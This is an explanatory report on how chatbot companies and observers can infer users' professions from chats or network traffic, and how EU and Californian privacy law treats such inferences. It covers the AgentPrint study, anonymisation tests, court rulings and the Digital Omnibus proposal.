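From a list of 55 agents, the 49 real people ranked the five they would use most in their daily work. Nobody monitored their traffic. The researchers then added to these rankings the kind of errors that AgentPrint makes in recognizing agents, and guessed each person's category from the result. The 69.1% therefore reflects how well a list of preferred agents predicts a person's category. A real observer would first have to collect such a list over days or weeks.

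That result is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the 49 participants fell into three categories: 13 were managers, 12 were technologists and 8 were in clerical and service jobs. A program that named those three categories for everybody would have been right 67.3% of the time. AgentPrint did clearly better on its first guess, which was right for 46.3% of the participants, compared with 26.5% for always answering "manager". With the 3,306 simulated users, naming the three largest categories would have scored 51.7%, well below AgentPrint's 73.9%.

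AgentPrint's first guess was right for more than 80% of the simulated managers and medical workers but for none of the lawyers and machine operators, partly because few of the available agents suited their work. The simulated users may also have been too typical of their professions. One language model described a working day from a job's title and description, and another chose agents to go with it, so a simulated doctor was unlikely to use an agent for planning holidays. The method is less of a threat to people who use ordinary text chats, because such traffic, the researchers write, reveals little beyond how long and how often someone chats.

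### Government access

Governments can obtain chat logs from the companies that store them. In the United States, for example, investigators can use a warrant to demand the contents of stored messages. They would receive a person's conversations along with account details, so they would know whose messages they were reading. In a long history, they would often find the person's job stated outright.

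How long a company keeps its logs matters to people who have nothing to do with a lawsuit. OpenAI said it could use the deleted chats it had set aside for the New York Times case only to meet legal obligations. Those would presumably include complying with a valid warrant, even though the chats were kept for a civil copyright case. In November 2025 the company said it was developing encryption that would make users' messages inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". If that works as described, courts and governments could not get readable chats from the company, but users would still have them on their own devices.

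Stored conversations have been handed over under court order, and the New York Times case is the clearest example. The AgentPrint study shows that network traffic can be used to profile chatbot users, but only in the laboratory. It lists undersea cables under government monitoring among the points that internet traffic passes through, but it doesn't describe any government using the method. All the traffic it analyzed came from automated test conversations that the researchers ran on three servers in Singapore.

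## Inferred professions under European and Californian privacy law

If a woman asks a chatbot about dosages, complains about night shifts and compares climbing routes, the company that runs the chatbot may conclude that she is a nurse who climbs at weekends, even if she never states her job or hobby. European and Californian law both treat that conclusion as her personal information, just like her email address, but her rights to correct or delete it are weaker.

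### A guess as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to come from that person, or even be true. The EU's Court of Justice was at first hesitant to treat conclusions about a person as personal data. In *YS* (2014), it ruled that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were. But in *Nowak* (2017), it ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data, because they expressed an opinion about the candidate.

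The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Drawing on the court's rulings, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, list three ways in which information can relate to a person:

- by content, if it describes the person;
- by purpose, if somebody uses it to evaluate or influence the person, even though it is mainly about something else, such as a car or a relative;
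- by effect, if using it could lead to different treatment for that person.

"Nurse" describes her, so it qualifies by content, and the company can identify her because she signs in.

Inferring a user's profession from her conversations is profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example by predicting their interests, health or performance at work. Profiling is legal if the company has a legal basis, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. Her rights under the GDPR work less well for inferred facts than for facts she supplied.

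The company has to tell the user what kinds of personal data it holds about her and why. In a 2024 Hungarian case about Covid certificates (C-169/23), the Court of Justice confirmed that the notice rules for data obtained from elsewhere also cover data that an organization generates itself. A privacy notice that mentions "inferred interests" would probably meet this requirement. To learn that the company has recorded her as "nurse, climber", she has to request a copy of her data.

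A user can demand the correction of inaccurate data, for instance if a company has guessed that she is a nurse when it is her husband who is one. But guesses are often probabilities. EU regulators' 2018 guidance on profiling gives the example of a medical computer system that puts a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. If the patient never gets ill, the entry isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it recorded only a likelihood. A company could defend "80% likely to be a nurse" in the same way. The user may also have to reveal her real job to get a false one corrected.

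If a user objects to profiling for direct marketing, which regulators generally take to include personalized ads, the company has to stop. Despite an objection, it can continue profiling for other purposes if it shows compelling reasons. Deleting the label "nurse" achieves little if the company keeps the chats, so objecting to the profiling may protect the user better.

The right to move data to a competing service covers only data a user "provided", so they could take their chats but not the profile inferred from them.

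The GDPR is stricter about decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An ad for nursing shoes would hardly count, but a life insurer automatically raising a customer's premium because she climbs probably would. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A company that sold inferred hobbies to insurers might therefore fall under the same rule.

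### Jobs that reveal a religion

The GDPR gives extra protection to facts about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, as well as to genetic and some biometric data. Companies can use them only under certain exceptions, such as explicit consent. Professions and hobbies aren't on the list. In a footnote, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives a hobby as an example of information that may not be sensitive but is valuable for targeted marketing.

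Some professions nevertheless reveal a protected fact. "Rabbi" reveals a religion, and "union organizer" very likely reveals union membership. The Court of Justice ruled on this kind of indirect disclosure on August 1, 2022, in case C-184/20, which concerned a Lithuanian law that put declarations of private interests online, including the names of partners. The court held that publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that a partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

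By the same reasoning, a company that labels a user "rabbi" is processing data about religion. "Church organist" is a harder case, because an organist needn't share the congregation's faith. The court has accepted some uncertainty, ruling in 2024 that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though customers may be buying for someone else (C-21/23). But it hasn't drawn a clear line on how strong the link must be, and if very weak links counted, nearly every fact about a person would be sensitive.

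A rule about mixed data may also protect the nurse. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, under which the whole of a mixed data set counts as sensitive if its parts can't be processed separately. Long chat logs usually contain something about health, religion or politics, so a program that reads her whole history to guess her job may be processing sensitive data, even though the job itself isn't sensitive.

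### When a chat log without a name is anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, a person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means reasonably likely to be used, considering the cost, time and available technology.

Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party's Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* summarizes the three tests for anonymity that the EDPB's predecessor published in a 2014 opinion. The EDPB's July 2026 draft revises these tests and will replace the opinion once final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until October 30. The last column of the table applies the tests to one user's long chat log with the name removed.

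| 2014 test | 2026 draft | Chat log without a name |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out: can someone isolate one person's records? | No Record Isolation: no combination of details belongs to only one person | Fails, because no two long histories are alike |
| Linkability: can someone connect records about the same person? | No Linkage: nobody can match the data with other records of the same person | Fails if the user describes a published project or reuses public posts |
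| Inference: can someone deduce a person's attributes from other data? | No Inference: the data allow no "specific and meaningful" conclusion | Depends on whether the user is identifiable |

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. Data that fail one are not automatically personal, but the holder has to check whether the failure would let someone distinguish a person from others and treat that person differently.

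In the draft, an inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be able to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must depend on the data in question rather than on general knowledge. The EDPB suggests testing this dependence by removing everything about the person from the original data and anonymizing it again. If the conclusion still follows, it didn't come from that person's data.

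Suppose the company publishes word lists like PEARL's, learned from thousands of users, and one list links "ward round" and "hold the dose" with nursing. Someone uses the list on the woman's Reddit posts and concludes that she is a nurse. Removing her chats would hardly change the list, so publishing it reveals nothing that came from her. If the company instead publishes her chat log without her name, removing her chats would remove the evidence, and the log fails the test if she is identifiable. In the EDPB's example of such a failure, data about a rowing club's members seem anonymous, but certain details show that a man called Alex was among them.

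Zaman and Garimella showed that a model could still infer users' countries from donated ChatGPT histories after filtering, and they take this as proof that removing explicit identifiers doesn't make chat logs non-personal. The EDPB's draft makes that conclusion less certain, because inferring that a nameless writer lives in India doesn't identify anyone and so isn't specific. A stronger reason to count the logs as personal data is that each is unique and may contain details that someone can match with other sources.

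Accuracy also matters for anonymity. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone estimates the salaries of all of an organization's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which. That doesn't violate the test. In Wen and Li's re-identification experiments, however, the models' confidence was a good guide to which names were right. A system with this ability threatens anonymity much more than its average accuracy suggests. None of this protects the nurse from the chatbot company, because even a wrong guess about a signed-in user is personal data.

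### Whose knowledge counts

The same log can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. In September 2025, the Court of Justice decided a case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks (C-413/23 P). The agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court ruled that coded comments aren't automatically personal data for everyone, since a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the writers. But the agency knew who the writers were when it collected the comments, so it should have told them about the recipient.

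A chatbot company that gives redacted logs to independent researchers would likewise have to inform its users, even if the researchers could never identify anyone. If the company hires a contractor to label the logs, the contractor must treat them as personal data whenever the company would have to, because the contractor works on the company's behalf.

Publishing logs is riskier, because anyone can then try to identify the people in them. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, and Li's attempts on Anthropic's interviews cost less than 50 cents each. The EDPB also considers a data set anonymous only if it protects everyone in it from being identified. Wen and Li proposed matches for 43 of Anthropic's 1,250 interviews. If the GDPR applied and even a few of those matches were right, the whole set would count as containing personal data, and the participants'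 consent to publication would matter a good deal.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, data wouldn't necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. This change could have made it easier for companies that receive redacted logs to avoid the GDPR.

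EU governments rejected that change on October 21, 2026, when they agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Negotiations on the final law can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The package was still pending on November 19, when a coalition of campaigners, unions and researchers appealed to lawmakers to protect people's rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

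The governments' text would also make it easier for companies to use personal data for AI without consent. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the text would make almost any use "in the context of AI" lawful, including of decades-old chats. This is a campaign group's reading, and the text does refer to people's right to object. But that right helps only people who know that a company is using their data, and people often don't know when a company is making inferences about them.

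The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Access requests are the main way to find out what a company has inferred. *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org's page of reports on the package, notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. Drivers might find it harder to request their work profiles if the company could dispute the purpose of the request.

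### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information "to create a profile about a consumer", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022). The profile can cover preferences, behavior and abilities, among other things. The definition also lists professional information separately, so an inferred profession such as "nurse" qualifies under both entries.

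The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) left unclear whether businesses had to show people the inferences they had made about them. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), from the state attorney general's office, concluded that they do if the business drew the inference from the kinds of information the law lists and used it to create a profile. This applies whether that information came from the consumer, the business's own analysis or another source, according to LexBlog's *CCPA's Right to Know Includes Inferences Drawn from Personal Information* (2022). The business can keep trade secrets about how it makes inferences, but to withhold the inferences themselves it must prove that an exception applies. Courts give such opinions considerable weight but don't have to follow them.

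Here is how the nurse's position compares in the two places:

| Can she… | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| see the conclusion? | Yes, on request | Yes, on request, if the company used it for a profile |
| correct it? | Yes, if it is inaccurate | Yes, if it is inaccurate |
| delete it? | Often, for example after a successful objection | Unclear, because the right covers information collected from her |
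| stop the chatbot company from using it for ads in its own chatbot? | Yes | Not under the general opt-out |

California's opt-out covers the sale of personal information and ads based on people's activity across different companies' services. A company that uses its users' chats to choose the ads in its own chatbot does neither. California also lets people limit the use of sensitive information, including religious beliefs, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them. This right could help a rabbi more than a nurse, because a rabbi's profession reveals religious beliefs.

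### Conclusions that nobody stores

Inferences are hardest to detect when a company discards them immediately after use, as ChatGPT's ad system can when it matches ads to a conversation by comparing their embeddings.

The GDPR covers this in principle, because even momentary use of personal data is processing. The nurse's rights are of little help, though. If she requests her data, she gets her chats but no entry for her profession, because none exists. Even if the company stores an embedding, she can't tell from its several hundred numbers whether it describes a nurse, let alone correct it. In California, the company could argue that it never created a profile.

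She could still object to personalized ads in the EU without knowing what the company concluded about her. Regulators can inspect how a system works, and they could test it by creating accounts that discuss nursing and comparing their ads with those shown to other accounts. This would show a pattern across users but not what the system concluded about any one person.

### A right to reasonable inferences

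Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argued that EU law protects what people provide much better than what others conclude about them. They called inferences "economy class" personal data because people's rights to know about, correct, delete and move them are narrower in practice, and companies can invoke trade secrets to limit those rights further. They also objected that the Court of Justice had treated data protection law as a way to check the data used in a decision, not whether the decision is sound. In *YS*, for example, the applicant couldn't use data protection law to challenge the official's reasoning.

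They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage a reputation and are hard to verify. Before using one, a company would have to explain

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge unreasonable inferences afterward.

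The company might have good answers to the first two questions if it used the nurse's profession to give her clinical answers, but weaker ones if it sold the information to an insurer. The third would be hard to answer in either case, because nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of professions inferred from real chat logs. Measuring it would require knowing some users' true professions, so a company might have to collect more personal data to show that its guesses are reliable.

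However, the proposal might not cover her, because the company could easily verify "nurse" by asking her. A prediction that she will quit within a year is harder to check and could do more damage if her employer saw it.

The law has arguably closed part of the gap since then. The court's later rulings cover sensitive facts that readers can deduce, data that organizations generate themselves, and scores that decide whether someone gets a loan. The GDPR's general requirements that companies use data fairly and keep them accurate also apply to inferences. But none of these rules requires a company to show in advance that each kind of inference is justified, which was Wachter and Mittelstadt's main demand.

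*Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, a 2022 philosophy paper, defends the "Inference Principle", which holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately can draw any conclusion from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. For example, a doctor who notices a patient's climbing calluses does nothing wrong by concluding that the patient climbs. If law should reflect morality, the principle counts against giving people special privacy rights over conclusions drawn about them.

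The principle is most convincing for drawing conclusions. It doesn't settle how someone may use them, and an insurer that raised the patient's premium because of the doctor's observation could still wrong the patient. Much also depends on what counts as obtaining information legitimately. The nurse gave the company her messages to get answers about dosages. EU law generally limits companies to using data for the purposes they collected it for, or compatible ones, so permission to answer her questions doesn't automatically include permission to profile her for advertisers.
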